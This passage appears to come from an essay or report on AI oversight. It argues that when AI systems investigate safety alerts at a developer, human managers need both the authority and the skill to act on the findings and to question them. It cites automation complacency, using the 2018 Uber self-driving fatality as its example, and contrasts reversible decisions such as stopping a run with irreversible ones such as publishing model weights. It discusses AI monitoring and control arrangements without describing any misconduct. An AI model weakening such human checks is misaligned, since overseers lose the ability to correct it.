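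Authority to act on findings would become more important if AI systems took over the investigation of alerts. Suppose a developer's staff can investigate 40 of the 200 serious alerts it receives each month, and managers act on half of the real problems they hear about. If an AI system investigates all 200 equally well, managers will hear about roughly five times as many real problems, but they will avert five times as much harm only if they still act on half of them. If they can deal with no more cases than before, the AI system will avert almost no additional harm.

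The people who hold that authority also need enough skill to question the AI system's conclusions. People are poor at supervising automation that usually works, because they stop paying close attention. Kroll and colleagues cite the self-driving Uber car that struck and killed a cyclist in 2018. The automated system had failed to recognise the cyclist, but prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the system failed. A manager who approves an AI investigator's conclusions without being able to check them would similarly carry the responsibility without adding much safety.

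There is no technical reason for a person to make every decision. Stopping a run is relatively safe to automate, since a person can usually restart a run that was stopped unnecessarily. Releasing a model is much harder to reverse, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can take them back.
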